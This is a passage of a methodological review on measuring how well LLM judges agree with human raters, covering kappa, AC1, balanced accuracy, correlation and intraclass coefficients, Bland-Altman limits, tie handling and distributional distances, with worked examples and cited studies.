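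Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of items. A pair counts in favour if people and the model both say yes to one item and both say no to the other, which gives 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs. It counts against if people say yes to one item and no to the other while the model says the reverse, which gives 10 × 20 = 200. People label the two items differently in 2,500 pairs, and the model does so in 2,400. Tau-b divides the difference of 1,000 by the square root of 2,500 × 2,400, which again gives 1000/2449, or 0.408.

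Five matching correlations on yes-or-no data therefore count as one piece of evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on machine judges and found that those reporting several correlations mostly used graded scores, on which the measures do differ. So counting matching correlations as separate evidence is a mistake to avoid, but not a common one.

Reporting Cohen's kappa alongside phi helps show whether the model and people label items yes at different rates. The ratio of kappa to phi depends only on these two rates. It is 1 when they are equal and falls as they move apart. Suppose an intervention makes the model label more items yes, and the four counts become 48, 2, 28 and 22. Raw agreement is still 0.70 and kappa is still 0.40, but phi has risen to 0.468. A researcher who reported only phi would report an improvement. The wider gap between phi and kappa reflects the difference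 in yes rates, since the model now labels 76% of items yes and people label 50% yes.

The gap does not show the direction of the drift. A model that had drifted equally far toward no (22, 28, 2 and 48) would get the same raw agreement, kappa and phi. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask for the four counts, or at least for precision (the share of the model's yes labels that people also gave) and recall (the share of people's yes labels that the model also gave).

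### When one label is rare

In Rao and Callison-Burch's second table, people label 10 of 100 items yes. The model labels five of those 10 yes, misses the other five and has no false positives, which leaves 90 items that both label no. Raw agreement is 0.95, even though the model missed half of the yes items. Chance agreement is 0.86, so kappa is 0.64 (phi is 0.69). A program that always answered no would have a raw agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of zero. Its phi would be undefined because it never answers yes.

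Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it depends on how common each label is. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the items that people label yes and 90% of those they label no. If half of the items are yes, its kappa is 0.80. If only 5% are yes, its kappa falls to 0.43, although its raw agreement is still 0.90 and its accuracy on each kind of item hasn't changed. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

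The drop in kappa when yes labels are rare is partly informative. Out of 1,000 items with 5% yes, this model would flag 140, and people would confirm only 45 of them, so anyone acting on the flags would be right to trust them less than the same model's flags on a balanced set. But kappas from sets with different shares of yes labels are not comparable. An intervention study that uses the same items and human labels before and after avoids at least this problem.

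### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that stays high when one label dominates. It assumes that raters are certain about some items and toss a coin for the rest. If nearly all the labels are the same, Gwet infers that there were few coin tosses and so little agreement by chance. With p for the average of the two yes rates,

AC1 = (p_o − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2p(1 − p)

For the first table AC1 is 0.41, close to kappa. For the second it is 0.94.

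Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, compared AC1 with kappa on diagnoses of personality disorders in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*. AC1 then spread through medical research. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) argue for AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, using 57 clinical trials classified by three evaluators. One question was whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three evaluators gave the same answer for 48 trials (84%), but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues suggest that AC1 may always be the better choice.

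However, their counts support kappa more than AC1. One evaluator never answered "community", another did four times and the third six times. Since the three were unanimous on all but nine trials, only one trial can have received that answer from two of them. The evaluators almost never agreed on which trials used communities, and a kappa near zero correctly reflects this. The high AC1 comes from the evaluators' agreement on "individual". Kappa is also very uncertain with so few "community" labels, and its confidence interval runs from −1 to 1.

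Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace the difference to AC1's chance-agreement term, γ, which is the probability that two independent raters with the same yes rate would *disagree*. As labels become more lopsided, this probability falls, so AC1 rises for the same raw agreement while kappa falls. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and never say no to the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest figure possible at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

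In the second table, the program that always says no gets an AC1 of 0.89, which seems to disqualify AC1 as a measure of whether a model can tell items apart. AC1 roughly indicates how often another rater would give the same label, but raw agreement shows this more directly.

Some researchers who work with machine judges still prefer Gwet's approach. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compares six judges with human ratings of legal search results and recommends AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, when ratings are skewed. For GPT-4o it reports raw agreement of 0.56, a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70 and an AC2 of 0.63 or 0.78, depending on the weights. This spread probably comes mainly from how the coefficients treat near misses on the four-step scale, rather than from skew. Raw agreement and ordinary kappa give no credit for a near miss, while AC2 does and alpha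 can. The example mostly shows that a coefficient is hard to interpret without its exact definition.

### Balanced accuracy

Another way to stop the common label from dominating is to score each label separately. Sensitivity is the share of people's yes items that the model also labels yes, and specificity is the share of their no items that it also labels no. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. It is 0.70 for the first table and 0.75 for the second, where sensitivity is 0.5 and specificity is 1. A program that ignores the items gets 0.5 regardless of how common each label is.

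Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for it as the way to choose a machine judge that will compare models, for example on how often they break a safety rule. Suppose a model breaks the rule in a share x of its responses. If the judge catches a share s of the violations and raises false alarms on a share f of the harmless responses, it reports a rate of

y = s·x + f·(1 − x)

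The difference between two models' reported rates equals the difference between their true rates multiplied by (s − f), where s is the judge's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate. This multiplier is Youden's J, so a judge with J = 0.5 reports half of the true difference. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

In one real case from Collot and colleagues, people found violations in 83 of 1,000 responses. Judge A caught 76% of them with a specificity of 0.85, and judge B caught 57% with a specificity of 0.92. Judge B has higher raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85) and, by the formula above, higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38). Judge A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge.

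The choice between the judges is closer when comparing models, because Judge A's extra false alarms add noise to every estimate. Dividing each judge's J by the standard deviation of its verdicts gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B at this violation rate, so the two judges would need almost the same number of responses to detect a small difference between two models.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1, a popular score that does not count correct "no" labels. They did not test kappa or phi. They also drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated judges were worse than chance.

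The argument also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's responses, which may fail if an intervention changes the style of the text. Balanced accuracy treats the human label as the truth. Collot and colleagues consider correction for chance irrelevant once the truth is known, but for moral or aesthetic judgements the human labels are only another set of opinions. Balanced accuracy is also imprecise when one label is rare. In the second table, half of its value depends on ten items.

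| Coefficient | First table (40, 10, 20, 30) | Second table (5, 5, 0, 90) | Always "no" on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.41 | 0.69 | undefined |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.39 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For a yes-or-no task with human reference labels, kappa and the four counts are usually the best choice, because readers can calculate everything else in the table from the counts.

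### Abstentions and ties

Models and people don't always commit themselves. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items and three possible verdicts, "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess". People and the judge agree on 30 met items, 20 unmet items and 10 that neither could assess. On another 20 items one side said met and the other unmet, and on the remaining 20 only one side abstained. There are three common ways to score this:

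| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out items where either side abstained | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Each row measures a different kind of agreement. Leaving out items where either side abstained measures how well the two sides match when both give a verdict. Counting abstentions as "unmet" measures whether they would pass the same items. Treating abstention as a third label also measures whether they find the same items impossible to assess.

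Under the first treatment, which excludes abstentions, an intervention can raise agreement just by making the judge abstain on items where it had disagreed with people. If the altered judge abstained on 10 of the 20 items where it had contradicted people, raw agreement on the remaining items would rise from 71% to 83%, even though no verdict had changed to match the human one. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore want the share of items that received a verdict reported next to the agreement figure.

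Ties in pairwise comparisons cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compare simulated job interviews. The two judges gave the same verdict in 30.5% to 76.5% of cases, depending on which systems had produced the interviews. When a tie from either judge counted as agreement with any verdict from the other, the range rose to 86.5% to 99%. GPT-4o called a tie in 32% of comparisons, so a large part of this agreement comes from cases where one judge did not pick a winner.

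The procedure can also produce ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed. The ties therefore mix cases where the answers are equally good with cases where their order swayed the judge.

### Averaging across criteria

Graders often score an answer on several yes-or-no criteria. Researchers can pool all the decisions into one table and compute a single coefficient, compute a coefficient for each criterion and average them, or reduce the decisions to one pass or fail per answer before computing the coefficient. These methods can give very different results.

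Pooling labels across criteria can produce a high kappa even when the judge ignores the answers. Suppose 95 of 100 answers meet criterion A and 5 meet criterion B, and a judge always says yes to A and no to B. Its kappa is zero on each criterion. But the pooled table has the counts 95, 5, 5 and 95, and a kappa of 0.90, because the judge always gives the more common label for each criterion. Reports should therefore give the figures for separate criteria first. If people gave every answer the same label on some criterion, phi is undefined and kappa is uninformative. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend listing the counts in that case instead of silently dropping the criterion.

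### Twenty-one machine judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest comparison of machine judges so far, shows how much these choices matter. It covers 21 models from nine providers, tested in March and April 2026, and about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons, including ties), JudgeBench (350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). All the judges got the same instructions, with randomness set to zero and built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

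| Benchmark | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.376 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| JudgeBench | 0.271 (Mixtral 8x22B) | 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| RewardBench | 0.616 (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.898 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The order of the judges changed from one benchmark to the next. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks.

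Some of this reshuffling is noise. On MT-Bench, judges next to each other in the ranking differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, and the standard error of each kappa is about 0.015 even if all the items are independent. Llama's fifth place there hardly distinguishes it from the judges in the middle of the table. But noise does not explain its kappa of 0.283 on JudgeBench, where half of the judges reached about 0.6 or more. A judge that matches people's preferences reasonably well can evidently be poor at spotting the correct answer, so a kappa from one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

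Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs, but it changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench items and 37% of the JudgeBench items when the two answers swapped places. A judge with no preference for a position would choose the first answer as often as the second if it saw every pair in both orders. The share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50% for Qwen and 12.5 points away for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an alpha of 0.988 between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable, with an alpha of 0.958, but changed its verdict after only 4% of swaps on MT-Bench.

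Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, but a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

### What 85% agreement on MT-Bench means

Norman and colleagues' main warning is that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, it exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and they conclude that a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, which is what three equally common verdicts would produce.

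If observed agreement is 85% and chance agreement is one third, kappa is (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.78, not 0.48. With the same observed agreement, a kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%.

The explanation is that Norman and colleagues compute raw agreement only on items where the human verdict is not a tie, while their kappa appears to cover all items. Zheng and colleagues (2023) report GPT-4's agreement with people both with and without ties, which shows how much difference this makes. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 and a human rater gave the same verdict in 66% of 1,343 comparisons. They agreed in 85% of the 859 comparisons where neither called a tie, but in only about a third of the other 484.

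| Comparisons used | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with ties as a third verdict | 0.66 | 1/3 | 0.49 |
| Only those without ties | 0.85 | 1/2 | 0.70 |
| Raw agreement without ties, chance agreement with ties | 0.85 | 1/3 | 0.78 |

The first row nearly reproduces the 0.48, so tie handling can explain the whole discrepancy. The 85% and the 0.48 are both plausible, but they describe different sets of comparisons. For GPT-4, leaving out ties accounts for 19 of the 36 points between 0.85 and 0.49, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17.

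Norman and colleagues' tables list no raw agreement with ties included, so the split for their 21 judges is an inference, but their alphas support it. On RewardBench, which has no ties, alpha and kappa match to three decimal places for every judge. On MT-Bench, alpha is lower than kappa for every judge, by up to 0.02. This happens when two raters use the labels at different rates, as they would if the judges called far fewer ties than people do.

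The advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still sound, but the size of the gap on MT-Bench doesn't measure how much agreement is due to chance. Raw agreement and kappa should always come from the same items.

### What a report of agreement must state

A report should include the full table of counts, or at least how often the AI and the human judges each used each label. It should name the exact coefficient, including any credit for near misses, and state how it treated ties, abstentions and unusable outputs and how common they were. If there are several criteria, it should state whether it pooled or averaged them. A study of an intervention must use the same coefficient and methods before and after, and should report the counts for both conditions.

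James also asks for a confidence interval. For the first table, Rao and Callison-Burch's variance formula gives a standard error of 0.09 for kappa, so the 95% interval around 0.40 is 0.22 to 0.58. If the decisions come in groups, such as several criteria for one answer, the bootstrap should resample whole answers, because decisions about the same answer are not independent.

Many papers describe the coefficient in words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary. Other authors draw them elsewhere. Zec and colleagues, for example, treat any value below 0.4 as a sign of discordance, including those that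 Landis and Koch called "fair".

The words also hide the effects of prevalence and the choice of coefficient. The model that is right on 90% of both kinds of item has "substantial" agreement with people when half of the items are yes, but "moderate" agreement when 5% are. In the second table, agreement is "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, though Vach and Gerke point out that the scale was never meant for AC1. In the first table, the confidence interval for kappa runs from "fair" to "moderate". None of these words shows whether the agreement is good enough for a given use, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how well people agree with each other on the same items.

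## Agreement on ratings, rankings and distributions

Two yes-or-no labels either match or they don't. Two marks out of ten can also be close, so anyone measuring agreement on graded data has to decide how much a near miss is worth. Suppose people and a model mark five essays on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
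| Model | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Model plus two points | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

The model gives the same mark as people only for essay B. Raw agreement is therefore 0.20 and ordinary kappa is 0.09, although the model is never off by more than one point. The last row shows the marks the model might give after an intervention that raises its mark for every essay by the same amount.

### Credit for near misses

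Weighted kappa gives each pair of marks a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every human mark with every model mark. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two marks. The model's marks differ from the human marks by 0.8 points on average, and the marks in the 25 pairings differ by 2.0 on average, so linear kappa is 1 − 0.8/2.0 = 0.60. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance, which averages 0.8 for the actual marks and 6.0 for the 25 pairings, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.8/6.0 = 0.87.

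*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (2012) questions the use of quadratic weights because exact matches on the middle category can have no effect on the coefficient. This happens here if people and the model both give a 5 to ten more essays. Exact matches rise from one in five to 11 in 15 and linear kappa rises to 0.68, but quadratic kappa stays at 0.87. The paper recommends linear weights for anyone who reports a single figure. That seems right if the model is to replace a human marker. If the aim is to tell good essays from bad ones, ten essays that everybody finds average are not much of a test, so it matters less that they leave quadratic kappa unchanged.

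Ordinal alpha, the version of Krippendorff's alpha for ordered data, replaces each mark with its rank among all the marks from both sides, with equal marks sharing an average rank. It then uses squared differences between ranks. For the essays, ordinal alpha is 0.89. This measure doesn't assume that the steps of the scale are equal. However, the penalty for confusing a 5 with a 7 depends on how many marks fall in between, so an intervention that shifts the model's marks also changes the penalties.

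### Three correlations

Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With h for the human marks, m for the model's and bars for means,

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(m − m̄)² ) = 13 / √(20 × 10) = 0.92

Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the essays, is 0.90. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of essays that people and the model order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. They agree on nine of the ten pairs and disagree about C and D, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Tau is usually lower than Pearson's r or Spearman's correlation on the same data, so a tau of 0.80 does not by itself indicate weaker agreement than an r of 0.90.

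These coefficients are equal on yes-or-no labels, but on graded data they can rank models differently. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares two invented sets of scores. One is noisy but roughly linear, and the other puts every item in the right order along a curve. Pearson is higher for the first set and Kendall is higher for the second, while Spearman is fairly high for both. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers. Adding one point at (100, 100) to the noisy scores raises Pearson's r to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is only 0.82. Kendall has the opposite weakness, because a swapped pair lowers it by the same amount whether people scored the two items one point apart or six.

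### A shift that correlation cannot detect

Adding two points to every mark the model gives does not change the marks' deviations from their mean or their ranks. The correlations therefore stay the same, but the measures of absolute agreement drop sharply.

| Measure | Model | Model plus two points |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Spearman | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kendall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.87 | 0.87 |
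| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Concordance correlation | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Mean difference (limits of agreement) | 0 (−1.96 to 1.96) | 2 (0.04 to 3.96) |

Correlation also fails to detect a uniformly harsher model. Suppose an intervention lowers the model's mark for every essay by two points, and the pass mark is 5. Before the intervention, people and the model both pass C, D and E. Afterwards the model passes only E, yet all three correlations are unchanged. This matters particularly for activation steering, which might well produce a uniform shift. On a real scale the shift is rarely perfectly uniform, because marks pile up at the top or bottom, and this alone may change the correlation slightly.

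Such gaps occur in practice. In *FindLink* (2026), average scores from people and from a machine judge correlated at 0.958 across 12 AI systems, but one system, Hunyuan-7B, got 3.48 out of 5 from people and 2.25 from the judge. Similarly, nine of the judges that passed Han and colleagues' correlation test failed the one based on kappa.

The choice of coefficient often matters less when both raters are human. In *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) found that quadratic kappa and four correlation coefficients mostly led to the same conclusion on their data. The coefficients should agree when raters have similar means and spreads, but an intervention can change these.

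### Intraclass and concordance correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each rating as an overall mean plus three parts: the item's own deviation, the rater's bias and noise. If these parts have variances σ²(item), σ²(bias) and σ²(noise), there are two versions:

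ICC(consistency) = σ²(item) / (σ²(item) + σ²(noise))

ICC(absolute agreement) = σ²(item) / (σ²(item) + σ²(bias) + σ²(noise))

Consistency ignores a rater's constant generosity or harshness, while absolute agreement counts it as error. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both, since a consistency figure well above the absolute one is a sign of bias. After the two-point shift, the figures for the essays are 0.87 and 0.58. (Before the shift, the absolute figure is slightly the higher of the two, because the estimated bias variance falls just below zero when the means are equal.)

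An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of several. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports four figures for reviewers' ratings of three systems: an ordinal alpha of 0.443, a Kendall's W (agreement among several rankings) of 0.503, a mean Spearman correlation of 0.646 and an ICC of 0.888. The ICC is far higher partly because it describes the reviewers' average and ignores constant bias. If five reviewers had rated each item, for instance, a single-reviewer ICC of 0.61 would give 0.888 for their average.

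In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) want researchers to state which form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) they used. Readers need to know whether the same raters judged every item, whether those raters represent a larger pool, whether the ICC describes a single rater or the average of several, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement.

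The concordance correlation coefficient is simpler and compares two sets of scores. With s² for each variance and s(h,m) for the covariance,

CCC = 2·s(h,m) / ( s²(h) + s²(m) + (h̄ − m̄)² )

For the essays, the CCC is 5.2/6 = 0.87, and after the shift it is 5.2/10 = 0.52. It equals quadratically weighted kappa if the variances and the covariance are computed by dividing by the number of items. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between faults that need different remedies. A CCC of 0.52 could come from a constant shift, too narrow a spread of marks or noise.

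### Differences in the units of the scale

The statisticians Bland and Altman proposed looking at the differences themselves. One subtracts the human score from the model's score for each item and reports the mean difference and the limits of agreement:

mean difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences)

If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall between the limits. For the essays, the differences are 1, 0, 1, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After the shift, the limits are just as wide but centred on 2, which makes it easy to see that the model gives higher scores but is no less consistent. For an intervention study, reporting the mean difference and the limits is therefore more useful than reporting any single coefficient.

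*Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* points out that the method assumes the mean and spread of the differences are the same along the whole scale. Bland and Altman suggested checking this by plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. *TRIAGE* gives an example in which one method measures 27 units lower than another on average, but the two are close at low values and diverge at values above 400. The essays have a similar but smaller problem. The model scores the weakest essay too high and the two best ones too low, and this pattern is included in the limits as if it were random scatter.

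The limits also don't show how much disagreement is acceptable. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* notes that researchers must decide this in advance, based on what the measurement is for. A two-point difference may be harmless in feedback on a draft but not in an exam.

### Why similar items lower the correlation

Correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how good the rater is. Suppose people and a model both perceive an essay's quality with independent errors of the same size. Their expected correlation is then

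r = (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, r is 4/5 = 0.80. If the essays are all about equally good, with a standard deviation in quality of 0.5 points, r falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, even though the model is as accurate as before.

*Beyond Correlation* (2024) tested this on speech recordings. When it split the recordings into bands by human quality score, automatic and human scores correlated less strongly within the bands than over the whole set. A similar effect appears when nearly everything gets top marks. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts and a machine judge gave near-ceiling scores on one dimension, leaving little variation on which to base a rank correlation.

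If an intervention makes all of a model's responses about equally good, or equally bad, the correlation between a machine judge and people will fall even if the judge makes the same errors as before. The mean difference and the limits of agreement are less affected because they don't depend on the spread of quality in the same way.

### Single items and whole systems

Researchers often average the scores of each system's outputs and then correlate the human averages with the judge's. This can give a very different result from correlating the scores of single outputs. Suppose the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, and every single score, from people or from the judge, has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5. Single scores correlate at 0.10, but the averages of 100 outputs per system correlate at 0.92 because averaging cancels nearly all the error.

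*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a milder version of this. Human and machine ratings of how guarded a response was correlated at 0.60 on 300 single responses and at 0.78 on the averages of 25 models. In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), the correlations were 0.93 to 0.97 for eight systems but 0.33 to 0.42 for 640 sentences. Part of that second gap arises because the system figures are Pearson correlations and the sentence figures are a form of Kendall's tau.

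High system-level agreement can justify using a judge to rank systems, but not to grade one student's essay. Averaging scores over a system's outputs, like averaging over raters, does not remove shared errors, such as a judge's dislike of that system's style.

System-level correlations are also fragile, because they are usually based on few systems. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined automatic measures of translation quality. One measure, YiSi-2, correlated with human judgements at 0.92 across 22 English–German systems. Removing two outliers, whose quality was far from that of the other systems, reduced the correlation to −0.01. Another measure, BLEU, had a correlation of 1 with human judgements for the German–English systems that people ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. Mathur and colleagues attribute such swings largely to small samples of systems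 that are very close in quality.

*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports the same difficulty for summaries. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, has a near-zero correlation with human judgements when systems have very similar scores. A model's scores before and after a mild intervention are usually this close, so a judge's high correlation with human judgements across a wide range of systems is weak evidence that it can tell the two versions apart.

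### Counting correctly ordered pairs

Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as people do, and it is easier to explain than a correlation. For the essays, it is nine out of ten. Ties complicate the measure, and they are common. In the English–German translations that Deutsch and colleagues studied, people gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, mostly because neither contained an error.

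They illustrate the problem with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic measure gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which invents a difference in all six pairs that people tied. The usual version of Kendall's tau, tau-b, rates the two almost equally (0.78 and 0.77), and some versions used in translation research give the second a perfect 1. Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a predicted tie as correct when people also have a tie:

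accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied on both sides) / all pairs

This gives 0.93 for the first measure and 0.60 for the second. It also prevents a measure from getting a higher average by giving equal scores to the hardest groups. This can happen with tau-b because it is undefined if all the scores in a group are equal, and researchers usually drop such groups.

A model that scores to several decimal places almost never produces a tie, so Deutsch and colleagues also choose a threshold below which a difference in scores counts as a tie, picking the one that gives the highest accuracy. A threshold chosen on one year's Chinese–English data worked poorly on the next year's, in which ties were far more common. For an intervention study, it seems safest to set the threshold on separate data and keep it fixed, because retuning it after the intervention could itself produce an improvement.

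The accuracy figure should also be compared with a baseline. On the English–German data, the best measure reached 0.605, while a program that called every pair a tie reached 0.534.

Whole systems rarely tie exactly, but ordinary pairwise accuracy counts even a tiny difference between two systems as a full win. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the confidence in each difference based on human scores with the confidence based on automatic scores. It was more stable than ordinary pairwise accuracy when there were fewer systems or fewer human ratings.

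### When people are divided

All the measures so far compare the model with one human answer per item. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a survey question and 40% answer no, and the model says yes every time. It matches the majority label but misses the 40% who answer no. One can detect this difference by comparing the shares of people who chose each answer, p, with the shares of the model's answers, q.

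Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q| = ½ (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.40

This means that 40% of the model's answers would have to change to reproduce the human split.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, a = (p + q)/2, which is 80% yes and 20% no here:

JSD = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/a) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/a) = 0.24

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.49 here.

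Wasserstein distance, also called earth-mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that answers must move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into the other. With two options one step apart it is 0.40, the same as total variation, but the two measures can differ on longer scales. Suppose a model always chooses "agree" on a five-step scale, as do 60% of people. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 steps if the other 40% choose "strongly agree" and 1.2 steps if they choose "strongly disagree". Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence are the same in both cases.

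Wasserstein is therefore the natural choice for ordered answers, but some questions have no clear order, and "refused" has no place on a scale from agree to disagree. For this reason, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances, along with their average. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) adds the differences in mean and standard deviation, which help distinguish a model whose average answer differs from the group's from one that makes the group look more uniform than it is.

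A model that said yes 60% of the time at random would have a distance of zero, but it would match a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the model that always says yes. Matching the distribution of answers and matching individual answers are therefore different goals. A model could also reproduce the overall 60/40 split while attributing young people's opinions to the old, and these distances would not reveal the error because they compare only the overall splits.

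Several other things affect the figure:

- How researchers obtain the model's distribution makes a large difference. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), asking models directly for a distribution gave divergences of 0.011 to 0.023 from people's answers, while asking for single answers gave 0.056 to 0.090.
- Distances are not interchangeable. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that the same models looked closer to people under Jensen-Shannon divergence than under a chi-square score. In the 60/40 example, 1 − JSD is 0.76, but the chi-square score 1/(1 + χ²) is 0.60 if the human shares serve as the expected values.
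- Divided questions produce larger distances. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's Wasserstein distance from people grew as human answers became more varied. Any model that concentrates on one answer will show this pattern, since the total variation distance of a model that always picks the majority is simply the share of people in the minority.
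- Small groups of raters inflate the distance. With five raters per item and a true split of 60/40, even a model with exactly the right distribution would be at an average total variation distance of 0.17 from the observed shares.

### Comparing similarity structures

Some judgements only make sense in relation to one another. For example, Studdiford and colleagues assessed steered models by asking which of two objects is more like a third. The simplest comparison is the share of these questions that people and the model answer the same way. But 46 objects form 45,540 such questions, and Studdiford and colleagues collected 2,500 judgements for each steering method, so people and models may answer different questions.

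They therefore turned each set of judgements into a map. An algorithm places the 46 objects as points on a plane and moves them until the distances fit the judgements as well as possible. If i, j and k are objects and D is the squared distance between two of them, the model behind the map is

probability of judging i closer to j than to k = f( D(i,k) − D(i,j) )

where f rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two distances are the same. The researchers set aside 20% of the judgements to check that the map also predicted answers it had not been fitted to.

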